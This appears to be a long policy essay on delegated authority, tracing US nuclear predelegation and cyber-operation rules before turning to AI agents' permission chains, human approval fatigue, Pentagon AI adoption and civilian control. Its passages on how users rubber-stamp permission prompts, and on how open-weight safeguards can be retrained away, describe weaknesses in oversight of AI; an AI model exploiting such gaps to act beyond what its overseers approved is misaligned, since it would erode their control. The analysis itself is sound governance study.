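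By then the instructions had the code name "Furtherance". Bundy's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, written for Johnson that September, describes four emergencies they covered. Two were an air or space attack on the United States and an imminent missile attack from the sea. For these, the instructions were essentially defensive and allowed nuclear weapons only against military targets in the air or at sea.

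Retaliation was far less limited. If a surprise attack left the president and his successors out of reach, commanders were to strike the entire "Sino-Soviet" bloc, meaning the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Goodpaster confirmed in March 1964 that this left out only Yugoslavia. According to a 1961 estimate in a National Security Archive document collection (2018), a full attack under the national war plan would have caused casualties of 71 percent in Soviet cities and 53 percent in Chinese cities.

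By 1964 the war plan allowed a living president to hold back strikes on China, or on particular countries in Eastern Europe. Commanders acting in his place apparently could not, so the president's death could have made a strike on China more likely even if China had done nothing. Tight instructions limited the commanders' discretion but also removed a choice that any sensible president would have wanted.

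On October 15, 1968, three months before he left office, Johnson corrected the instructions, which had been in force for more than four years. His advisers had unanimously recommended the change at a meeting the day before (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the old version "dangerous." Commanders could now respond to the country that had attacked, and could make a limited response to a small or accidental strike. They were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

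Accounts of the old version differ on what would have triggered it. According to the National Security Archive's 2018 collection, it required confirmation of a nuclear explosion on US territory, but according to Burr's 2012 account, it allowed a nuclear response even to a conventional attack. The Archive's copy of the meeting notes supports Burr, since an adviser said that a nuclear response to conventional attack "is now in the plan". The two accounts may describe different emergencies covered by the same instructions. Censors have removed so much of the 1964 text that outsiders can't settle the point.

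### What is still secret

Feaver and Geers report that up to seven commanders had the authority to launch nuclear weapons at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They add that the United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of this authority. Bruce Blair, whose launch estimates appear above, concluded that predelegation lasted at least through the late 1980s. These claims could both be true if the government never carried out the plan, withdrew only part of the authority, or restored it later.

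When the first documents came out in March 1998, a White House official refused to comment on whether predelegation continued, but other sources said some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. In 2001 the Defense Department's representative on the declassification panel apparently objected to releasing the full Eisenhower instructions because some of the text related to current war plans. The objection is weak evidence that predelegation continued, since a passage about targets or procedures could have remained in use after the delegation ended.

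The public doesn't know whether any US commander holds such authority today, or on what terms. Burr suggests that plans for keeping the government running after an attack may have replaced it by making a lawful successor more likely to survive. Under the public rule, only the president may order nuclear use, but an outsider can't confirm that the rule has no secret exception.

### Always, never and under civilian control

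Predelegation is one answer to a conflict Feaver identified among three demands. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authority. They also want civilians to control nuclear weapons much more strictly than ordinary ones.

These demands conflict. A weapon with a coded lock is useless if the code never arrives. Giving the code to a general solves that problem but weakens civilian control and the protection against unauthorized use. Civilian control also differs from preventing unauthorized use, because a military council that never made a mistake could meet the demands for reliability and safety without giving civilians any say.

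Feaver distinguishes assertive from delegative command by which demand a country favors. Assertive command keeps the weapons under central political control, so that they aren't fired without an order from the top. Delegative command gives lower-ranking commanders both the authority and the ability to use the weapons, so that they can still fire if the leaders are dead. Engineers would call the first "fail safe", and nuclear strategists call the second "fail deadly".

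Two later writers found this division too static. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, a study of India, Pakistan and South Africa, argues that every nuclear state must eventually give the people who will fire its weapons the ability to use them, so what matters is when. Narang (2019) makes the same argument in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*. He thinks Pakistan keeps tight control in peacetime but would probably loosen it early in a war with India, while China would wait until very late. The United States was unusual during the Cold War because so much of its force was usable in peacetime, including by submarine crews who had lost contact with Washington.

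Their point is persuasive, but it concerns ability. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, stress that most nuclear states keep the authority to use the weapons at a much higher level than the ability to use them. Eisenhower's commanders had permission, but they could not have acted on it without the means. Predelegation has to give commanders both authority and ability, which is why people disagree about its effect on civilian control.

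### Can delegation strengthen civilian control?

Feaver and Geers argue that delegating authority in advance can be compatible with civilian control when the alternatives are worse. They start from the president's right to delegate, since no president could run a government without handing some powers to subordinates. Instructions given in advance stand in for the order the president would have given if he could, so a commander who follows them is still obeying an elected civilian.

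The argument then depends on how the president delegates. The authority is conditional, so in normal times the commander has no more right to use nuclear weapons than anyone else. Only a few trusted senior officers receive it. The president can make the terms as narrow as he likes, for example by allowing only defensive weapons, and can take the authority back once communications return. If all this holds, legal authority stays with the elected leadership even while a general is using it.

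Two alternatives to delegating authority in advance are succession and devolution. Under the law of succession, the presidency passes to the vice president, then to the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet. A nuclear attack could kill or isolate many of these people, and few of them would know how to manage a nuclear war. Under devolution, command would pass automatically from the president to the secretary of defense and then down through the senior officers. This is faster, but it gives the military far more power than narrow instructions given in advance would, and if communications failed, several people could each believe they were in charge.

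A government could instead accept that its nuclear force might not retaliate until a lawful successor appeared. That would protect civilian control better than predelegation does, but it would also weaken the promise of retaliation, which is why Cold War planners rejected it. The case for predelegation is therefore strongest if retaliation must be certain and quick. It is weaker if enough submarines would survive for a successor to respond days later.

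The history supports some of the premises better than others. Eisenhower attached conditions and tried to keep the number of recipients small, though Ellsberg's account casts doubt on whether he kept it small. Johnson's 1968 revision shows that a president can narrow the terms, but bad terms had survived until then because hardly anyone was allowed to read them. Authority is easy to take back on paper but much harder to take back during a war, when a commander could recall bombers but not launched missiles.

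Feaver and Geers themselves raise a more serious objection, that a commander with predelegated authority can make an unauthorized use look authorized. Predelegation is meant for when nobody can reach the president, so the commander must already have everything needed to issue a valid order. A lock that needed a fresh code from the White House would defeat the purpose. But the commander could also issue the same order when there is no emergency, and the crews who receive it could not tell the difference. The checks on crews described in the previous section, such as paired keys and authentication codes, don't help, because his order would pass them all.

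In 1957 LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviet Union massing its planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. The instructions Eisenhower later issued did not permit that.

Feaver and Geers consider the risk tolerable if commanders keep strictly to the terms of their authority, and they note that the armed forces work hard to ensure such integrity. That is reasonable for most officers, but it replaces a physical barrier with trust in their character. Presidents were trying to avoid relying on that trust when they took the weapons out of military hands in the 1940s. Predelegation can preserve civilian control in law, but in practice that control depends on the people it is meant to restrain.

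### Cyber operations: permission for acts that happen often

No commander ever used the nuclear instructions, so nobody knows how they would have worked. There is more experience with delegated authority in cyber operations, which are actions taken through computer networks, from blocking hostile traffic to disabling a foreign government's systems. They are much more frequent than nuclear strikes and usually much less destructive, and their effects can often be reversed.

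Feaver and Geers write that leaders might delegate authority over cyber operations because attacks can spread in seconds, often use methods nobody has seen before, and involve technology few politicians understand. But some reasons for caution are stronger than they were in the nuclear case. A missile's origin is clear, while a hacker can route an attack through computers in several countries, so a quick counterattack may hit the wrong party. Because most cyberattacks are survivable, leaders also have less need to run the risks of delegation.

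The need for speed is a stronger reason to delegate defensive cyber operations than offensive ones. In 2008 the Pentagon found malicious code on its networks that had arrived on a USB flash drive. It could remove the code and ban flash drives without knowing for certain who was responsible. Retaliating with a sophisticated attack on a foreign network may take months or years of preparation, which leaves plenty of time to ask the president. Feaver and Geers therefore expected any delegation to be mostly defensive and doubted that political leaders would go much further, but President Donald Trump did so within a year of their study.

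The earlier rules came from President Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) of October 2012, a secret document that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. It required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", including deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. Several departments reviewed proposals, and critics complained that this let one reluctant department hold up an operation. The directive also had an emergency exception, resembling Eisenhower's instructions, that let the head of a department act against an imminent or ongoing attack if there was no time to get the president's approval.

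In August 2018 Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which his government kept classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a March 2020 speech that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. The president can approve a type of operation and its limits, and leave individual decisions to the Pentagon. In November 2022 the news outlet CyberScoop reported that President Joe Biden was about to approve a revised version that kept most of this authority.

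| | Nuclear instructions of 1959 | PPD-20 | NSPM-13, as officials describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act without a new presidential decision | A few top commanders | Department heads, in an emergency or where serious consequences were unlikely | The secretary of defense, within delegated limits |
| Did the president have to be out of reach? | Yes, or there had to be no time to ask | Only for the emergency exception | No |
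| Type of permission | A backup for a catastrophe | Mostly specific authorization | Standing permission for routine use |

The middle row of the table shows the largest change. Eisenhower's delegation took effect when the normal system failed, but delegation under NSPM-13 is routine. The secretary of defense may act on an operation the president hasn't looked at, even when the president is available.

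Officials say the new rules led to more operations and faster approval, but they have published little evidence for measuring the change. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee in March 2021 that the command had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election from foreign interference. There is no comparable public count for the years under PPD-20, and no published figure for how long approvals took before and after the change. Activity probably rose, since that was the purpose of the new rules, but the size of the increase is unknown. The president also continued to make some individual decisions. Trump later said he had personally authorized the 2018 operation against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda online.

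Congress has more opportunity to review military cyber operations than it had with nuclear predelegation, which stayed secret for decades. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. A December 2019 law also requires it to tell them within 15 days when the president delegates new authority over such operations. Review after the fact would be of little use in a nuclear war, but after a cyber operation the committees can still question the people responsible and change the law before the next one.

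### When delegation preserved control

The nuclear and cyber cases suggest that a president who delegates authority keeps meaningful control under these conditions:

- The president understands the terms and reviews them regularly. Johnson approved "Furtherance" in 1964 as more or less what Eisenhower had signed, and did not remove its most dangerous feature until 1968.
- The person acting can check that the conditions are met. Confirming a nuclear explosion is easier than identifying a hacker, so a cyber commander needs more freedom to block an attack than to retaliate for one.
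- The terms limit how much force to use and against whom, as well as when to act.
- The recipients are few, and they can't pass the authority on without the president's approval.
- The authority ends, or returns to the president for review, when the reason for delegating it has passed.
- Someone outside the chain of command learns of each serious use soon enough to do something about it. Cyber operations can meet this condition because most of their damage is limited, whereas nuclear predelegation had to rely almost entirely on the other five.

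## Who authorizes the use of AI

In his nuclear instructions, President Eisenhower delegated authority directly to a few commanders. Permission to use an AI agent usually passes through several organizations before it reaches the person who gives the agent a task. Each organization permits something broader than the action the agent eventually takes. An agent can therefore alter a customer's record with everyone's permission even though nobody has considered that particular change.

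### The chain of permissions

The developer decides whether to release a model, who may have it and on what terms. The terms forbid some uses and allow the rest, so they give standing permission to customers, most of whom the developer will never meet. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw this permission by closing an account or retiring the model.

The developer also chooses the default settings, which apply to everyone who doesn't change them. In March 2026 Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, required users by default to approve every file change and command. Teams could turn on "auto mode", in which an automated check makes these decisions, but only with an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. On August 14 auto mode became the default for new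 sessions on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users or administrators who didn't want it then had to turn it off.

Customers often get access to a developer's model through a cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer access to Claude, and in August auto mode stayed off by default on their platforms while Anthropic planned the change with them. A provider decides which models to offer and to which customers, and it can suspend a customer's service. It makes these decisions for whole groups of customers, not task by task.

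The customer's management then approves a product for certain kinds of work, and an administrator turns that approval into settings. In Claude Code, the administrator can fix the default mode for the whole organization or disable auto mode. The administrator may also connect the agent to the organization's data, often through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an OAuth permission such as "files.read" doesn't record the task's purpose, which documents it concerns, who may receive them or when the task ends. An agent given access for one job will therefore still have it for the next.

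The user gives the agent a task, which is usually the most specific permission in the chain. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that an account holder's right to authorize an agent should be revocable and limited to what the account holder may already do. Under that rule, a clerk who can't delete accounts couldn't have an agent delete them either. But if an administrator has given the agent its own login with broader permissions, the clerk may be able to delete accounts through the agent.

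Finally, the agent chooses individual actions, and it may pass part of the work to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to track such handovers, considers it easier to limit the data an agent can reach than to limit everything it might do. This may be one reason permissions so often name a database without specifying what the agent may do with it.

### One change to a customer record

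Suppose a sales manager at an insurance broker asks an AI agent to merge duplicate customer records and update addresses. The table shows who has permitted what.

| Who | What they permit | Specific or standing | How they can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Business use of the model, within its terms | Standing | Close the account or retire the model |
| Cloud provider | The broker's access to the model | Standing | Suspend the service |
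| The broker's management | Use of agents on customer data | Standing | Change the policy |
| Administrator | Reading and writing in the customer database | Standing | Revoke the agent's access |
| Sales manager | This clean-up | Specific about the task, standing about each record | Stop the agent |
| Agent | Nothing: it selects two records and merges them | No person decides, unless the settings require approval | Does not apply |

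The agent finds two records for a Daniel Moore at the same address and merges them. The records belong to a father and son, and the son stops receiving his renewal notices. Everyone in the chain permitted merging records, but nobody considered whether these two should be merged. The manager came closest, but he was thinking about duplicates in general.

Specific authorization helps only if the person giving it can see the relevant facts. If the broker had required approval for each merger, the manager would have seen a request with one name and one address, and he would probably have approved it because the two records look like duplicates. A request that also showed two dates of birth would have given him a reason to refuse.

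Any of the five parties could stop the agent's next action, but withdrawing permission wouldn't separate the two records. Only the broker could do that, and only if it has kept a backup. The developer and the cloud provider would probably never hear of the mistake.

A stricter arrangement would require several people to approve an action. *Overlaying Governance* lists this as a type of delegation, and it resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. A broker might sensibly use it before an agent deletes a thousand records, but using it for every merger would take more time than the agent saves.

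### How closely people supervise agents

In ordinary use, people leave most small decisions to the AI agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read the transcripts and attributed each decision to the person or the agent. By this classification, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. A direct count of actions showed that one instruction led to about ten on average and sometimes to more than 100.

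Many users let the agent take those actions without asking for their approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, and that the share was over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experience may have made people more trusting, or less trusting people may have stopped using the product earlier. Anthropic says that by the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 43 percent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve, for example, anything run through the programming language Python. Such a rule permits almost any command in practice, though it looks limited.

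How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on the user than on the kind of work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and asked how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1 percent. The remaining 70 percent may reflect individual habits for particular activities, or measurement error. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without looking closely. Standing permission mostly did not follow the risk of the task, though ideally it would.

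A user who does receive requests may not read them. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of inattention because most prompts are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too. A controlled test by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which looks like fatigue. The automated check in auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

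Those testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than engineers handling their employer's data. Anthropic also had a product decision to defend. Independent surveys support the same conclusion, though they rely on people's accounts of their own habits. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still did so. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

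For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. Neither this survey nor the one by Wu and colleagues used a representative sample, and Wu and colleagues had to discard nearly two-thirds of their submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

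A user who reads an approval request carefully may still not know what it permits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. These counts come from collected reports, so they don't measure how often such problems occur.

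People reject more of what an agent proposes when they can see the whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some users who reject a plan must want a better one, but the rejection at least shows that they read it.

Setting rules in advance might reduce fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 Americans who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's private messages. One group decided on each action individually. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. A third reviewed only the actions that an automated check flagged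 as doubtful.

People who wrote rules blocked about 40 percent of the actions that went too far, compared with about 60 percent for people asked to approve every action. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision until the moment of action, and then they usually said yes. Their approvals were the main reason for the lower rate, accounting for 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

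It is debatable whether those approvals were mistakes. Someone who lets an assistant read private messages has authorized it to do so, even if the original task did not require it. The simulation also put no real money or messages at risk. Yan does show that people readily widen an agent's permission when it asks, and that writing a rule doesn't commit them to a limit.

Interrupting an agent is another way to keep control of it. New Claude Code users interrupt about 5 percent of turns, where a turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Experienced users interrupt about 9 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, or to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much. In the survey by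 Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command. Interruption seems to work well for keeping an agent on course, but it can't restore a file that the agent has already deleted without a backup.

Nearly all this evidence comes from programming. Software accounted for almost half of the 998,481 agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that every other field had only a small share. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the sampled actions, with the share falling from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for complex ones. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible. Claude made these estimates too,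 and Anthropic couldn't see later reviews in customers' own systems.

Agents outside programming may still be rare, but people already use AI for serious matters. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing the text. A group at Stanford found that more than half involved consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations and usually adapted the answers before using them.

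### AI in the US military

The Pentagon has given much of its workforce standing permission to use AI. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum in January 2026 to remove bureaucratic barriers, encourage experimentation and bring advanced AI into defense work quickly. Some of those barriers are presumably approval requirements, so fewer people may now review a use of AI before it begins.

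The department's main route to commercial AI is GenAI.mil, a platform it launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The platform passed a million users in two months, according to Collins (2026), in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in a panel discussion that the number of its AI users had risen from about 80,000 to about 1.5 million within a year. That figure may include people who logged in only once. GenAI.mil alone had more than 1.3 million users by then, so most of the growth probably came from opening one platform to everybody rather than from individual decisions that someone's job required AI.

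GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Collins had listed both as available in May, but the officials who spoke to Vincent described them as new. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that months of security testing came first. The models may handle sensitive but unclassified data. This clearance determines what information staff may enter but leaves most of the choice of task to them. Claude is absent because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on terms of use, so either a developer or a buyer can keep a model off the platform.

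Michael divides the department's AI into three layers: enterprise operations, intelligence and warfighting. He says warfighting is the main focus. The new ChatGPT service belongs largely to the enterprise layer, since it supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. Access to GenAI.mil doesn't give users authority to attack, and the figure of 1.5 million doesn't show how many people use AI to analyze intelligence or select targets.

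The boundary between office work and combat could still shift. In May the Pentagon set up a 180-day pilot task force to place AI experts in operational units, bring AI into live missions and support battlefield decisions. Function creep is a risk if a tool that the department approved for paperwork can be used in combat under the existing login, without new approval.

The Pentagon's rules for writing software are more detailed. Its instruction "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since September 8, 2026, encourages teams to use AI. Under the instruction, developers and their teams "remain fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of AI-generated code (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). They must treat such code as unverified and review it like any other. A person must also approve AI-generated changes to functions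 critical to security or safety.

Teams working on the department's proprietary software may use only AI services that have gone through its formal cybersecurity approval, according to the news site MeriTalk. Teams must record which models and versions they used, and designated authorities must be able to audit how teams use these services. Teams thus have standing permission to write code with AI but need specific authorization for critical changes.

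Reviewers may not be able to keep up with the code that agents produce. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace. A Pentagon team in that position might approve a change it doesn't fully understand and still be accountable for it. The rules that Harper and MeriTalk describe also mostly cover the code itself, but a coding agent can delete data or expose a password while it works, and the finished code may show no trace of this.

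### When the model is open-weight

A developer can close a customer's account because the customer's requests pass through computers that the developer or a partner cloud provider controls. The developer gives up that control when it releases a model's weights, because users can then run the model on their own machines. It gives permission once, at release, and afterwards it does not receive those users' requests and cannot switch off their copies.

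If the insurance broker ran such a model on its own servers, the cloud provider would no longer be part of the chain. The developer could only try to enforce its license in court if it learned of a breach. Permission would depend on the broker's management, administrator and staff, within the limits of the law. A private person who runs the model at home fills all three roles, so nobody else has to agree or can revoke access.

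Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards optional. Anthropic can change its automated check to block another kind of command for everyone who uses it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but no one has to install it. Before release, a developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but someone who holds the weights can retrain it to comply.

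Some users of open-weight models still depend on a supplier because they lack the hardware and rent it from a cloud provider, which can suspend the service. They can take the same model to another provider, so a refusal by one company inconveniences them but does not prevent them from using the model.

An organization may have good reasons to want this independence. A hospital that runs its own model needn't worry that a developer will retire it or change its settings mid-year. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wants to prevent "AI vendor lock". Running a model on its own servers would make the department less dependent on suppliers than choosing among three companies does. No outside company could then cut off access if the department used the model in a way its developer had forbidden.

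## What wide delegation does to civilian control

If the Pentagon runs AI models that no outside company can switch off, the limits on their use have to come from inside the government, and civilian control requires civilian authorities to set them. More than a million people in the department now use AI, so it is unclear whether anyone at the top can set meaningful limits.

The worry is easier to test as an argument in steps:

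1. Civilians control a military technology only if they decide on its strategic uses, meaning those that could start, widen or lose a war, or set the terms on which others decide.
2. To set terms that matter, civilians must know how people use the technology, be able to stop a use, and be able to punish anyone who breaks the terms.
3. Nobody can know about, stop or punish millions of uses a day.
4. So civilians lose control of any technology that so many people use.

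The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The requirements in the first two steps seem reasonable, but the claim about numbers would also support conclusions that are false.

### Why rifles don't end civilian control

Soldiers fire rifles and artillery without asking the president. Civilian leaders approve rules of engagement that set out when force is allowed, and commanders add rules of their own. Soldiers then decide within those rules whether to shoot. In a large war, they make thousands of these decisions a day. Hardly anyone thinks this means civilians have lost control of the army.

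Peter Feaver, cited above on predelegation, explained how civilian control works in *Armed Servants* (2003). He borrowed principal-agent theory from economics, where it describes relationships like the one between a company's owners and its managers. In his account, civilians are the principal and the military is the agent, which knows more about the work and may want something different.

In Feaver's terms, the military "works" when it does what civilians want and "shirks" when it follows its own preferences instead. Even a hardworking general is shirking if he exaggerates the cost of an operation he dislikes. Feaver also holds that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers should carry out a lawful policy even if they think it is a mistake.

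Whether officers shirk depends partly on how far their wishes differ from those of civilians, and partly on what they expect to happen if they are caught. In simplified form, shirking pays when:

gain from shirking > chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × cost of the punishment

Civilians can raise any of the three quantities on the right without watching every act. They can send inspectors, demand reports, or rely on journalists and rival services to raise the alarm. They can also lower the gain on the left by promoting officers who share their aims.

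Suppose inspectors read one AI session in 100, chosen at random. If a unit breaks the same rule in 300 sessions, they have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, so heavy use makes bad habits easier to catch. But they have only a 1 percent chance of seeing a disastrous use that happens once, so civilians need to approve the rare and grave uses beforehand.

### Can civilians know, stop and punish?

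AI use is in some ways easier to monitor than gunfire, because prompts pass through computers that can keep a record. Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, records a risk score for prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic can't see the scores, so they help civilian control only if somebody in the government reads them and tells a civilian who can act.

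The government's break with Anthropic also shows how well civilian leaders can stop a use of AI. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop. It used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after talks with the company had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Civilian leaders could cut off thousands of office workers in days but had more trouble where operations depended on the product, so dependence seems to have limited their control more than the number of users did.

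Military law lets commanders punish people who disobey orders, however many people use AI, but a wide standing permission leaves few orders to disobey. An officer who may use AI for any lawful purpose breaks no rule by asking a chatbot to rank targets, even if the secretary of defense would have been appalled. Analysts can use Feaver's theory to identify shirking only where civilians have made their wishes reasonably clear.

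The theory also deals mainly with agents who want something different from their principals. Punishment may deter an officer who has different aims, but it does little to prevent a model from making a mistake that everyone involved wanted to avoid. The people who approved or used the model may deserve blame, and fear of blame may make them more careful, but preventing the mistake mostly requires testing the model and setting limits on it before use.

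### When AI shapes what civilians decide

Unlike rifles, AI can shape the information that reaches the secretary of defense. If staff throughout the Pentagon use AI to summarize intelligence, estimate casualties and draft options, the secretary could make every important decision personally and still choose only from what the models produced, without anyone breaking a rule. An inspection might not help, because the secretary's sense of what is normal would come from the same reports. This dependence is a more serious threat to civilian control than the number of times AI is used.

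However, leaders already depend on others for information, even where presidential authority is strongest. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that giving one person launch power also gives enormous influence to whoever supplies that person's information and criteria for deciding. Military planners write the options, so the military can have a great deal of influence even when the president alone can authorize a launch. Anyone who accepts this arrangement as civilian control can't reject AI-assisted advice merely because civilians didn't produce it.

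AI makes it harder for civilian leaders to question the advice they receive and to get independent views. A president can ask the head of US Strategic Command why an option is missing, but an officer who relied on an AI summary may not know what it left out. Advisers can check each other's work only if they reach their views separately. If the intelligence staff, the policy staff and the Joint Staff all put a question to the same model, the secretary of defense may get the same answer from all three and mistake it for agreement among experts.

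Staff could tell the secretary where AI contributed to an estimate, and one team could work without it or with a different model. Both remedies take time, so they make more sense for decisions about war than for routine briefings.

### Which autonomous weapons need high-level approval

Senior officials do have to approve the use of one kind of military AI in advance. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own once activated. It allows these weapons and doesn't require a person to approve each attack, but designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

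| System | Special approval under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon, before formal development | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| The same weapon, before fielding | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets a person has selected | None |
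| Human-supervised local defense, such as a ship's guns against incoming missiles | None |
| Autonomous system that uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming | None |

Two of the three officials at each stage are civilians. The officials must consider whether the weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions, whether it will stay within the commander's limits on time and area, and whether it has passed legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review. The officials approve a type of weapon and leave decisions about individual attacks to commanders, so civilians set the terms of a standing permission.

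Decision-support tools can fall outside this review. A program that searches drone video and recommends targets to an officer is not a weapon if it can't fire anything. A weapon whose software finds and ranks possible targets still counts as semi-autonomous as long as a person makes the selection. Ordinary testing, security rules and the law of armed conflict still apply, but the three senior officials don't have to approve the tool.

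This exemption assumes that the person's selection is a real decision. An officer who accepts 200 recommendations in a shift may be doing little more than clicking. Anthropic's coding testers appeared fatigued, which is a reason to ask how closely such an officer looks, although the testers weren't soldiers choosing targets. A widely used recommendation tool could also affect more attacks than an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon fields in small numbers.

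The directive is department policy, so a secretary can rewrite or cancel it without a vote in Congress. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI. The directive may therefore change, and it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on the details above.

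### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The question of who sets the terms became a public fight in 2026. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

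In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

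In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

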